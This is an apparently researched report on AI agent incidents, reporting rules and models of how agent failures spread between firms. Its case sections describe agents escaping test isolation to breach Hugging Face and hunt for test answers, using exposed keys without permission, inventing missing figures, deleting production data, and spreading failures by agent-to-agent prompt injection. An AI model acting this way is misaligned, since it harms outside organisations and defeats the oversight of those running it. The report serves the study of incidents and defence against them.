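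Australia has since decided to make such reports compulsory. The Czech magazine Computertrends, in *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, reports that the government accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and a new regulator could penalise them. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and until then companies can choose whether to disclose these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law.

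### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish it.

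OpenAI's framework sorts cases by how much investigation they need, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying outsiders, have no fixed timetable, but Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of them "as soon as possible".

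OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, a group of agents was supposed to use only local files, but one agent uploaded some to the public internet so that the others could read them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In another, an unreleased model searched a code-hosting site for exposed access keys and used them without permission. The model still could not find the figures it needed, so it made them up, according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour*.

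The Medicare case was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Tom's Hardware suggests it was left out because it affected an outside party and so belonged on the slow track. The framework therefore sets its firmest deadlines for the cases that matter least to outsiders. Publishing a security weakness before its owner can fix it would be dangerous, so delaying publication is reasonable, but the owner can still be told privately without delay.

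MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* describes the criteria OpenAI announced on 25 September for notifying owners. OpenAI gives notice if a model may have bypassed security controls or made an online service less available, or if misaligned behaviour otherwise harmed a website or service. It had notified more than 100 organisations by the time of Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, and expected its review of about 50 petabytes of data to take months.

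In October, Singapore asked for immediate notice of AI incidents, and OpenAI agreed in principle but set no deadline. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the company contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. He added that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know at once (*OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, The Straits Times).

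Under European data protection law, regulators treat a firm as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, which is close to Lehane's standard. The firm then has 72 hours to report the breach and can supply the details in stages. OpenAI could offer the same terms to any government, sending a short warning first and the analysis later.

OpenAI's framework is one model provider's voluntary policy and covers behaviour that OpenAI can observe. Deployers have no role in the process when an agent misbehaves inside their own systems. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

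### The American practices for control incidents

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training or testing of AI agents. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, says the main concern is advanced agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare case fits that description well.

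The document defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator has in place to limit the task or keep the agent under human oversight. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cyber security incidents, in which a computer system is the target. An agent that breaks into another firm's computers causes both. An unauthorised payment can be a control incident even if there is no break-in.

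An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a hidden line in an invoice makes the procurement agent pay a criminal, the document treats the payment as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. If the agent pays the wrong account on its own initiative and against the firm's rules, the event could be one. The definition also covers near misses, which are events with a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident.

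This distinction helps an investigator, because a hijacked agent and a disobedient one need different fixes. But it can be hard to draw in the first hours, when the firm may know only that the agent did something strange. A reporting form should therefore let the firm answer "unknown" and update the answer later.

The last three practices concern reporting. Organisations should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach the final target. They should meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should also tell the public as early as feasible. The National Law Review notes that courts and insurers may come to treat the practices as a measure of reasonable care.

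The Mitiga executive objects that the document is written for laboratories and leaves out the organisations their agents harm. None of the known victims was training or testing an agent at the time of the incident. The executive also criticises the document for excluding prompt injection and for its advice on what to monitor. That advice covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act.

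The criticism describes the document's scope fairly, although the agencies acknowledge that it only "may" apply to deployers. Mitiga also sells incident-response products to the companies the executive considers neglected. Still, the point about evidence is sound. A laboratory can see which requests its agent sent, but only the organisation that received them can see all their effects, so an investigator needs records from both.

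NIST's plans could eventually cover deployers. It intends to update its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would deal with cyber security incidents that involve AI, and NIST is considering another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The furniture maker's wrong payments would fall under the second part, but the guide would not oblige the firm to report them.

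### Public records of incidents

Where no law requires a report, outsiders rely largely on public databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news articles and labels them using AI. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, mostly news stories, and its editors group stories about the same event. AIAAIC, an independent project, compiles a similar public list. MITRE instead invites firms to submit cases in confidence and shares anonymised versions with other members.

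The news-based collections contain only what journalists heard about and found interesting, so they are likely to miss a series of small payment errors. English-language cases are probably overrepresented. MITRE's method can capture incidents that never made the news, but only if a firm notices the problem and chooses to share it.

Automatic labelling adds noise to the OECD's monitor. *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* is an entry based on a security vendor's warning about agents. The monitor's AI correctly labelled it a "hazard", an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, because the article described no actual harm. A count that treats every entry as an incident will therefore include some marketing.

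The records also lag behind the incidents. The Medicare breach happened in June, but no public database could have listed it before late September. The most recent months will therefore tend to look safer than they were.

Even a complete count would not give a rate, because a rate also needs the number of agents in use and how much work they did. The number of recorded incidents is roughly:

recorded incidents = agents in use × incidents per agent × share of incidents recorded

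Suppose that in one year the number of agents triples, each agent becomes half as likely to cause an incident, and closer press attention doubles the share of incidents recorded. The recorded count triples (3 × ½ × 2 = 3), even though each agent is safer. The sharp rise that Halamish and Tokarev found from December 2025 could be a mixture of all three, and their data cannot separate them.

The total also depends on how incidents are defined. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 incidents that four leading developers disclosed between July and October 2026, but puts the likely number above 80 after adding other documented cases. OpenAI warns that its six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. These records show how agents can fail, and each confirmed case proves that such a failure is possible. Estimating how often agents fail would require a defined group of firms to report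 every incident and how much work their agents did.

### What would connect two reports

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio and a hospital in Lyon each discover that their AI agent has paid the wrong account. The hospital reports the error to its national authority under NIS2, and the manufacturer tells only its insurer. Both agents run on the same model, which the provider updated the night before. Nobody will notice the connection unless both reports record the model version and reach someone who can compare them.

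NIS2 and DORA do ask for the likely root cause in the final report, but neither requires the version of an AI model. Participants at NIST's workshop asked for common reporting formats, and for detailed records of the models, agents, identities and outside suppliers involved. A report that allowed investigators to compare incidents would need at least these fields:

| Field | What it could reveal |
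|---|---|
| Model provider and exact model version | A fault in a shared model |
| Agent product, with the version of its harness | A fault in the software around the model |
| Tools, connectors and cloud services, with versions | A compromised or faulty component |
| Last change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions | An update that preceded both failures |
| Times of the first harmful action and of discovery, in a single time zone | Whether the failures happened together or one followed the other |
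| What the agent did, and what it had permission to do | The same behaviour under different descriptions |
| What the agent read beforehand, or a digital fingerprint of it | The same injected text at both firms |
| Credential used, and who issued it | A stolen or overly broad key |
| Cause: attacker, agent's own error or unknown | Whether to look for a criminal or a defect |
| Other organisations affected, with their case numbers | A link between the firms |

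A single time zone matters because even the date of the Medicare breach differs between the United States and Australia. A fingerprint, a short code computed from a text, lets firms compare texts without revealing them. The comparison fails if the attacker changes a word in each message, so investigators may also need a redacted copy of the text.

Matching incident reports by model name alone would produce too many false matches. If 40% of agents run on one model, two unrelated incidents will both involve it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Among 100 unrelated reports, about 790 of the 4,950 possible pairs would match on that model by chance. If 1% of agents use a particular version of a connector, the expected number of chance matches on that version is only about 0.5, so a match on it is a much stronger reason to investigate.

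Many deployers could not fill in the form today. Those using ready-made agents may not know which model version was running at the time of the incident, so their contracts would have to require the vendor to tell them. They would also need to keep the agent's inputs and outputs. Participants at NIST's workshop warned that an AI system may behave differently when investigators recreate the same conditions, so failing to reproduce a fault does not rule it out.

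## Have agent failures spread from one firm to others so far?

Yes, several have, but none has interrupted essential services and harmed the wider economy. In three of the six best-documented cases, AI agents themselves broke into another organisation's systems. In the other three, the fault was in the software or credentials around the agent.

### One chat agent's keys

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to handle sales enquiries. It needs access to customer records, which many companies keep with the software firm Salesforce. Each company therefore gave Drift an access token, and a thief who obtained those tokens could enter every connected account.

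An agent failure spread from one firm to others in August 2025. Google's investigators report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that a thief exported large volumes of data from one company's Salesforce account after another from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. The number with confirmed losses may be lower.

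The thief got in through Drift, and the theft reached so many firms because they had all connected that product to their records. The thief did not need to deceive the agent, and nothing suggests that the agent's model misbehaved. Salesforce's core platform had no flaw either.

The thief searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Any of these might have opened another system, which would have turned a common shock into contagion.

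On 20 August, Drift's owner, Salesloft, worked with Salesforce to revoke all of the application's tokens. This shut the thief out of every connected Salesforce account at once, 12 days after the first known access. Salesloft had indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August the investigators found that the thief had also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored with the product as compromised.

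### A malicious software update

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface, and developers often build agents with it. On 24 March 2026, attackers known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The code stole credentials and left a hidden way back into the computer, according to the OECD entry *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026).

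The attack was the latest in a chain of break-ins. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* quotes researchers who trace the chain to 28 February, when an automated bot stole an access token from Trivy, a free security scanner. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua, repaired the visible damage, but the attackers kept some access. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in the automated process that builds new versions of the package, and TeamPCP obtained the credentials needed to publish LiteLLM through the compromised scanner. This is contagion in the strict sense, because the attackers used the access gained in each break-in to carry out the next.

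The first malicious version appeared at 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered it 69 minutes later, because a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until their system crashed. Without that mistake, the discovery might have taken much longer. An hour later, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and closed the discussion using stolen accounts.

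According to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, PyPI quarantined the package after about three hours, and LiteLLM is usually downloaded 3.4 million times a day. If downloads were spread evenly through the day, there would have been about 425,000 in those three hours. The number of firms that installed the malicious code is unknown, but it is far smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many of them request a fixed older version.

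Agents did not cause this failure, and the same method works against any popular package. But packages for building agents are attractive targets because they are often installed on systems that also hold the keys to a firm's models and cloud accounts.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards off. About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they coordinated with one another and found a way onto the internet. The breach of Hugging Face lasted from 8 to 13 July.

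The agents caused this failure, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they also used accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the agents exploited a flaw in the code of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, but did not compromise Modal's own infrastructure.

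Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. It also checked its published software packages and found them clean. Other developers download these models, datasets and packages, so a single altered file could have spread the failure to many more firms.

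A second group of incidents is closer to a common shock. Agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside companies during security tests connected with the same testing firm, Irregular. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists three organisations reached by Anthropic's models, one by Meta's and three by Google's, or seven in total if none appears twice. All three developers traced the incidents to misconfigured test environments connected to the internet.

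*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also reported a link to OpenAI's incidents, although the test behind the Hugging Face breach was OpenAI's own. The Mitiga executive writes in TechRadar that Anthropic's models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The shared fault was therefore in the test setup, which gave agents from different developers access to real companies. The agents then did the damage, in one of Google's cases by guessing a password.

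Such events seem to be rare per test run. Anthropic found its three after reviewing more than 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. The agents' task in those tests was to break into something, so the rate is little help in estimating the risk from an agent that processes invoices.

In one incident on TechRadar's list of victims, a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious PyPI package that came from the laboratories' testing. Few systems were affected, but TeamPCP had used the same route against LiteLLM.

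In the most recent case, an agent escaped from one researcher's test environment and, in October 2026, broke into an internal tool at WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software to other software companies. WorkOS's sales staff used the tool to look up customers. The agent ran on ARTEX, a free program that carries out simulated attacks largely by itself.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) is unusually frank about the company's mistakes. The tool was open to the internet, accepted a predictable credential and had no limit on requests. The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. An employee noticed the heavy use of a connected system only after the copying had finished. The records included customers' contact details and excerpts from their support conversations.

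The breach did not reach the login products that WorkOS's customers build into their own software. If a similar escape had reached those products, it could have affected many firms at once.

ARTEX has also become popular with criminals and spies. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a group Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state used it in a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. The agents in those attacks did what their operators wanted. The attacks are evidence that agents help attackers spread harm, which is a different problem from the failure of an agent a business has deployed.

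### Failures of agents in ordinary business use

All the break-ins by agents described so far came from tests or research, as did the one at Australia's Medicare portal. It is harder to find cases where a business's own agent made a mistake that harmed another firm. PocketOS is one, and another comes from Halamish and Tokarev's collection. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* reports that an internal agent at AWS disabled part of a live environment, and the service was down for about 13 hours. No published account of either case describes the failure spreading beyond the service's own customers.

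More often, a failure harms only the agent's owner. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

A flaw in an agent product can affect many more organisations than a mistake by one agent can. Grok Build is a coding agent from SpaceXSI, the developer of the Grok models, and people use it to make small web applications. It protected each application with a link containing four random words. But it put those words in the domain name, and some services record domain name lookups in databases that anyone can search, so outsiders could find the links.

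Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reports that a flaw exposed data from thousands of users, including a hospital group, a fire department and SpaceXSI itself. Six other affected companies were in the Fortune 500. Claroc, the security firm that found the flaw, estimated that about 2% of the exposed applications held material of high or critical severity. SpaceXSI took down 24 of its own applications but, according to Claroc, left other users' applications open. The flaw was in how the product published the agent's work, rather than in any decision the agent made, and was the same for every customer.

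The six cases compare as follows:

| Case | What failed first | Organisations reached | Time until stopped | Who stopped it | Agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Security of stored access tokens | Potentially over 700 | 12 days | Salesloft and Salesforce | Point of entry |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Security of a tool used to build the package | Unknown | About 3 hours | PyPI | None, but the package is used to build agents |
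| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation of OpenAI's test | Hugging Face and accounts on four services | About 5 days | Hugging Face | Cause |
| Tests linked to Irregular, 2026 | Isolation of the test environments | Up to seven | Not published | Anthropic found its cases in a later review | Cause, after a setup error |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | Isolation of a researcher's test | One, plus data about its customers | 5 days | WorkOS, after the copying had ended | Cause |
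| Grok Build, November 2026 | Design of web links | Thousands of users, including large firms | Not fully stopped | Some of the affected organisations | Point of entry |

The failures in these cases spread through tokens, software packages, exposed tools and web links, which connected businesses long before agents existed. None of the cases involved one firm's agent corrupting another's.

### Shared technology without agents

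The largest recent failures of shared technology did not involve agents. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI* (McManus, 2024) describes thousands of people stranded at airports and elsewhere. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Parametrix that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in direct losses.

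For systemic risk, whether an incident stops services matters more than how many firms it affects. Stolen Drift tokens exposed hundreds of organisations, but their systems kept running while the thief copied data. CrowdStrike's update stopped machines and the services that depended on them.

Even the CrowdStrike outage is a borderline case under the definition used here. It interrupted essential services, including air travel, but the estimated loss was about 7% of the roughly $79 billion of goods and services the American economy produced each day in 2024. The full cost was higher, because the estimate leaves out smaller firms and other countries, but the disruption was probably still too small and brief to noticeably harm the economy as a whole.

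Cloud outages are similar. On 20 October 2025, a failure at AWS lasted for hours and affected thousands of customers. It began in the directory that computers use to find one another, and spread to services that depend on that directory, including those that check logins. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, put the insured losses between $38 million and $581 million. The wide range shows how rough such estimates are. They leave out uninsured losses, so they can't be compared directly with the CrowdStrike figure.

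An outage at a model provider can stop agents at many firms at once. In September 2026, users reported failures at ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the same minute. Insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini* reports that the coding agent Cursor also went down almost immediately, because it depends on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses could no longer use Cursor to write or change code, even though its own software might have been working.

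The cause is uncertain. Insider.gr suggests a fault in cloud or network infrastructure, partly because users reported trouble with unrelated services too. But people who lose their connection may blame whichever service they were using. The evidence that all four broke down at once is weaker than the evidence, from the Cursor failure, of dependence on model providers.

Shorter outages are fairly common. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows Digital Reliability Cracking Under AI’s Weight* (2026) reports that Claude and other large services have fallen short of the traditional standard of 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A coding team can usually wait out a longer outage than that, but a firm that relies on an agent to process payments may have more trouble if it no longer has staff who can process them by hand.

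### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations suffered outages within a week of one another in November 2026, and many people suspected a single cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes seven of them. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) adds details of the stated causes:

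| Date | Organisation | What people lost | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and the Copilot assistant | Defect in a network fix, combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Departing flights nationwide, for more than four hours | New router that flooded the network during a cable replacement |
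| 16 November | United Airlines | Some departures on time | System outage, with no further detail |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Prompt payments | Software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, music and support services | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-in to its website and app | "Technical issue" |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network | Security patch, during scheduled maintenance |

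The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* reports that Senator Josh Hawley was sceptical and said that if the outages were a coincidence, it was the greatest in history.

How surprising the week was depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they occur independently at an average of two a week, about 0.45% of weeks would have seven or more, or roughly three weeks in 13 years. If the average is one a week, the expected number of such weeks in 13 years is about 0.06, and a coincidence becomes hard to believe. The right average depends on what counts as a major outage, which depends partly on press attention. Few people would have heard about trouble signing in to Marriott's app in a quiet week.

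TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) reports that the researcher Rohit Krishnan found this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. A week this bad is unusual, but one should occur about every 13 years. The timing of this one is a reason to look for a common cause, but it doesn't show that there was one.

The stated causes are more informative than the timing. A router added during cable work and a defect in Microsoft's servers have no obvious connection. The organisations gave different, specific accounts that later investigations can check, which is some evidence against a single fault. However, they had reasons to reassure the public, and first explanations of an outage are sometimes wrong.

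AI tools could still create a weaker link between firms by raising the chance of an outage at every firm, even if no failure passes from one to another. The tools are finding many more software flaws, so technology staff have more urgent repairs to make, and a hurried repair can break a system. Observer reports that Microsoft's November security release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier.

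The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed such patching for the NSA's outage, the only one of the seven whose stated cause clearly fits the theory. Microsoft's defect was also in a fix, but the company began installing that fix in the summer and did not say what it was for. The Observer writer, who advises technology executives, believes the pressure played a part in some of the outages but has no inside knowledge of any of them. The theory would be much stronger if records showed that several of the organisations had rushed security patches just before their outages.

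Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the source of its outage, and no other organisation named them as a cause. The November outages therefore do not count as agent failures that spread.

### The count and its limits

Five of the six agent cases spread beyond one firm, one was local, and none was systemic. The WorkOS case counts as local because the agent disrupted only one firm's systems, although it also exposed data about that firm's customers. The Hugging Face case barely counts as spreading, and only because of the accounts on other services. None of the six interrupted an essential service such as payments, electricity or hospital care.

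These proportions do not describe agent failures in general, because these cases are notable for having spread from one organisation to another. Halamish and Tokarev's larger collection, RIAMO, gives a better idea of the ordinary pattern. It reports that 137 of its cases involved real damage. Most of the deletions among them probably hurt only the agent's owner and its customers, but RIAMO does not sort cases by how far they spread, so it cannot provide a total for local failures.

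The true number of failures that have spread between firms is almost certainly higher than five. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of those may be trivial, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face breach as the most severe the company has identified. But by the Mitiga executive's count, about half of the incidents the laboratories have disclosed reached an outside party, so the total would rise even if only a small fraction of those under investigation proved serious.

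Victims often cannot tell that an agent was responsible, or whose agent it was. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face recognised an AI agent at work but did not know whose it was until OpenAI came forward five days after the public disclosure. WorkOS learned the source of its breach only because the researcher read its announcement and got in touch. Otherwise, the case would probably have been recorded as an ordinary theft by an unknown hacker.

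Companies that deploy agents may miss even more cases than the laboratories, which found many of theirs by searching stored records of their agents' actions. Few businesses have the records or the staff to do the same, so the shortage of confirmed cases from ordinary business use is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The finding that no agent failure has been systemic is more certain, because people would notice if payments stopped or hospitals closed. But if an agent's faulty change caused a large outage, outsiders would know of the agent's role only if the company investigated its own records and published what it found.

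## By what routes could a failure spread, and what would make it large?

No agent failure has yet been systemic, so researchers rely on mathematical models to work out how one could become systemic. A failure could reach many firms by four main routes. A fault in a shared model or tool can affect every agent that uses it. A supplier's outage can leave all its customers without a service. A failure can pass from one agent to another when they are connected. And agents can make a small problem worse by reacting to one another.

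Nagaraj and Lee cover all four in the later chapters of their paper, where they move from the expected harm of a single agent to the behaviour of large numbers of agents. Much of the mathematics they use is older than AI agents. Vasicek's and Gordy's models of loan portfolios show why holding many loans does not protect a bank from a recession that hits all its borrowers. Eisenberg and Noe, and later Gai and Kapadia, modelled how one bank's default can cause the next. Newman's work on epidemics gives the threshold above which a disease spreads through a large part of a population. These models fit agents less well in one respect, because contracts record what banks owe one another, but few firms have a comparable record of how their agents are connected.

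### A fault in a shared model or tool

Suppose each agent has a 1% chance each month of a fault that costs its firm *M*, and that the faults are unrelated. Among 10,000 agents, about 100 will fail in a typical month. The average loss per agent stays close to 0.01*M*, so an insurer could plan for it.

Now suppose instead that each month there is a 1% chance that a bad model update makes all 10,000 agents fail together. The expected monthly loss is still 0.01*M* per agent, but on average nothing happens in 99 months out of 100, and every firm loses *M* in the remaining month.

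Because the expected loss hides this difference, Nagaraj and Lee use *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss in the worst cases. Take the worst 5%. In a typical 100 months, the worst five are the month of the bad update and four months with no loss, so the average over those five is *M*/5. The general calculation is:

expected shortfall = chance of the shock × loss ÷ share of cases counted = 0.01*M* ÷ 0.05 = 0.2*M*

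The number of agents does not appear in the formula, because each additional agent fails in the same month as the others. (The formula applies when the chance of the shock is no greater than the share of cases counted.) With unrelated faults, bad luck at one firm offsets good luck at another, and the figure falls towards the expected loss:

| Number of agents | Expected shortfall per agent, unrelated faults | Expected shortfall per agent, shared fault |
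|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2*M* | 0.2*M* |
| 100 | 0.034*M* | 0.2*M* |
| 10,000 | 0.012*M* | 0.2*M* |

These figures are per agent, so the total loss from a shared fault still grows with every agent added.

Real agents would have both unrelated faults and shared ones. Nagaraj and Lee prove that as the number of agents grows, the unrelated faults average out but the shared ones remain. In one of their simulations, a firm with a single agent needed a notional reserve of $2,245 to cover a bad outcome. The reserve fell to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent with 256 agents on the same model. The dollar amounts depend on inputs Nagaraj and Lee chose.

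Expected shortfall can also hide an improvement. If the firms split evenly between two models, each with its own 1% chance of a bad update, a bad month becomes about twice as likely but causes half the loss. The average over the worst 5% of months is still 0.2*M*. Yet a single bad update now disables half the agents instead of all of them, which could determine whether essential services keep running. The average over the worst 1% does reflect the improvement, because it falls from *M* to about half of *M*. A regulator who used this measure would need to look at more than one cut-off.

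If someone causes the fault deliberately, its probability also depends on how many firms use the model. Suppose an attack on one firm's agent costs $100,000 and brings in $1 million. An attack on the shared model costs $10 million, because the provider defends it well and the police would pursue the attacker, but brings in $50,000 from every firm that uses it. Once more than 218 firms use the model, attacking it is more profitable than attacking one firm's agent. These amounts are invented, but Nagaraj and Lee derive the same kind of threshold, above which the risk per agent rises as more firms adopt the model.

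An attacker who wants disruption rather than money would target the shared model sooner. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that past incidents are a poor guide to the worst case, since most recorded attacks come from criminals who prefer easy targets. Their argument is plausible but hard to test, because the record would look much the same if few attackers wanted large-scale disruption.

### Loss of a shared supplier

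The same calculation applies when a supplier fails, but the harm is different because an outage stops agents, whereas a bad update leaves them running and doing the wrong thing. Nagaraj and Lee's examples of shared suppliers include cloud regions, market-data feeds and the interfaces through which firms use a provider's model.

The loss from an outage depends mostly on how long it lasts and whether customers have another way to do the work. Suppose the procurement agent handles 50 invoices a day, and staff can process 20 a day by hand. After a two-hour outage, the agent can catch up the same day. After an outage of ten working days, the firm has 300 unpaid invoices. If thousands of firms are in the same position, their suppliers miss payments from many customers at once, and the failure reaches businesses that don't use agents.

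A firm could switch to another model provider, but that provider may not have enough capacity if everyone switches on the same day.

Fixing a dangerous fault can also cause an outage. When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, they stopped the thief but also disconnected every customer. A provider that discovered a serious fault in a widely used model would face the same choice on a larger scale, because withdrawing the model would prevent further wrong actions but halt every firm that could no longer work without it.

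### Contagion along links

Contagion requires a link between agents, such as a shared credential, a shared folder or an exchange of messages. The *branching ratio* is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises:

branching ratio = links per agent × chance of transmission along each link

If each agent links to six others and has a 10% chance of compromising each one, the first agent compromises 0.6 others on average, those compromise 0.36 more, and so on. The whole outbreak averages 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first. The average stays that small whether the network has a thousand agents or a million.

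If the chance of transmission is 25%, the ratio is 1.5, and each round of the outbreak tends to be larger than the last until few untouched agents remain. Let *S* be the share of agents that a large outbreak eventually reaches. The average agent has 1.5*S* links that would bring the failure to it. In a large random network, the chance of having no such link is *e*^(−1.5*S*), and only agents without one escape. Therefore:

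*S* = 1 − *e*^(−1.5*S*)

The solution is about 0.58, so a large outbreak reaches about 58% of the agents. A failure that starts at a random agent also has about a 58% chance of becoming a large outbreak, and otherwise it dies out early.

The outcome changes abruptly when the ratio passes one:

| Chance of transmission, with six links | Branching ratio | Size of outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 2.5 agents on average |
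| 15% | 0.9 | 10 agents on average |
| 20% | 1.2 | 31% of all agents, if it takes off |
| 25% | 1.5 | 58% of all agents, if it takes off |
| 33% | 2.0 | 80% of all agents, if it takes off |

A small error in estimating the chance of transmission could therefore lead to a completely wrong forecast.

A compromised agent can also spread a failure without stolen access, by sending another agent a persuasive message that makes a harmful request look authorised. This is prompt injection with an agent as the sender. Nagaraj and Lee add the ratios for the two kinds of transmission. If technical links give a ratio of 0.8 and persuasive messages give 0.4, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak could reach 31% of the agents. A security team that checked only the technical links would wrongly conclude that any outbreak would die out.

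Adding the ratios is correct only if a persuaded agent can spread the failure in both ways. If it can only pass on the message, both ratios stay below one and the outbreak dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think that agents in a shared workspace can usually spread a failure in both ways, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read.

Experiments suggest that agents can be easy to draw into a harmful plan. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, tested agents in 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, the agents took a prohibited action 0 to 5% of the time, depending on the setup. When they took over a half-finished job in which a harmful plan was already under way, the rate was 40 to 95%, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the harmful action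 directly.

These rates probably overstate the chance of transmission in a business. Wu and colleagues had a modified model write the harmful plans, then presented them to each agent as work in progress. A procurement agent may be less likely to act on a message from a supplier's agent. The experiment also covered only one step, so it did not show a failure passing from agent to agent.

The same study found links that developers may not have intended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups that researchers use to test agents. In one, the popular coding agent mini-SWE-agent, the default settings put supposedly separate environments on a common network, and the team could pass data between them. An organisation that counts only the connections it designed may therefore underestimate its branching ratio.

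### Dividing agents into groups

*Segmentation* means dividing agents and systems into groups so that a failure in one group cannot spread to the others. If 10,000 agents form five equal groups, an outbreak with a branching ratio of 1.5 reaches at most about 58% of the group where it starts, which is 12% of all the agents.

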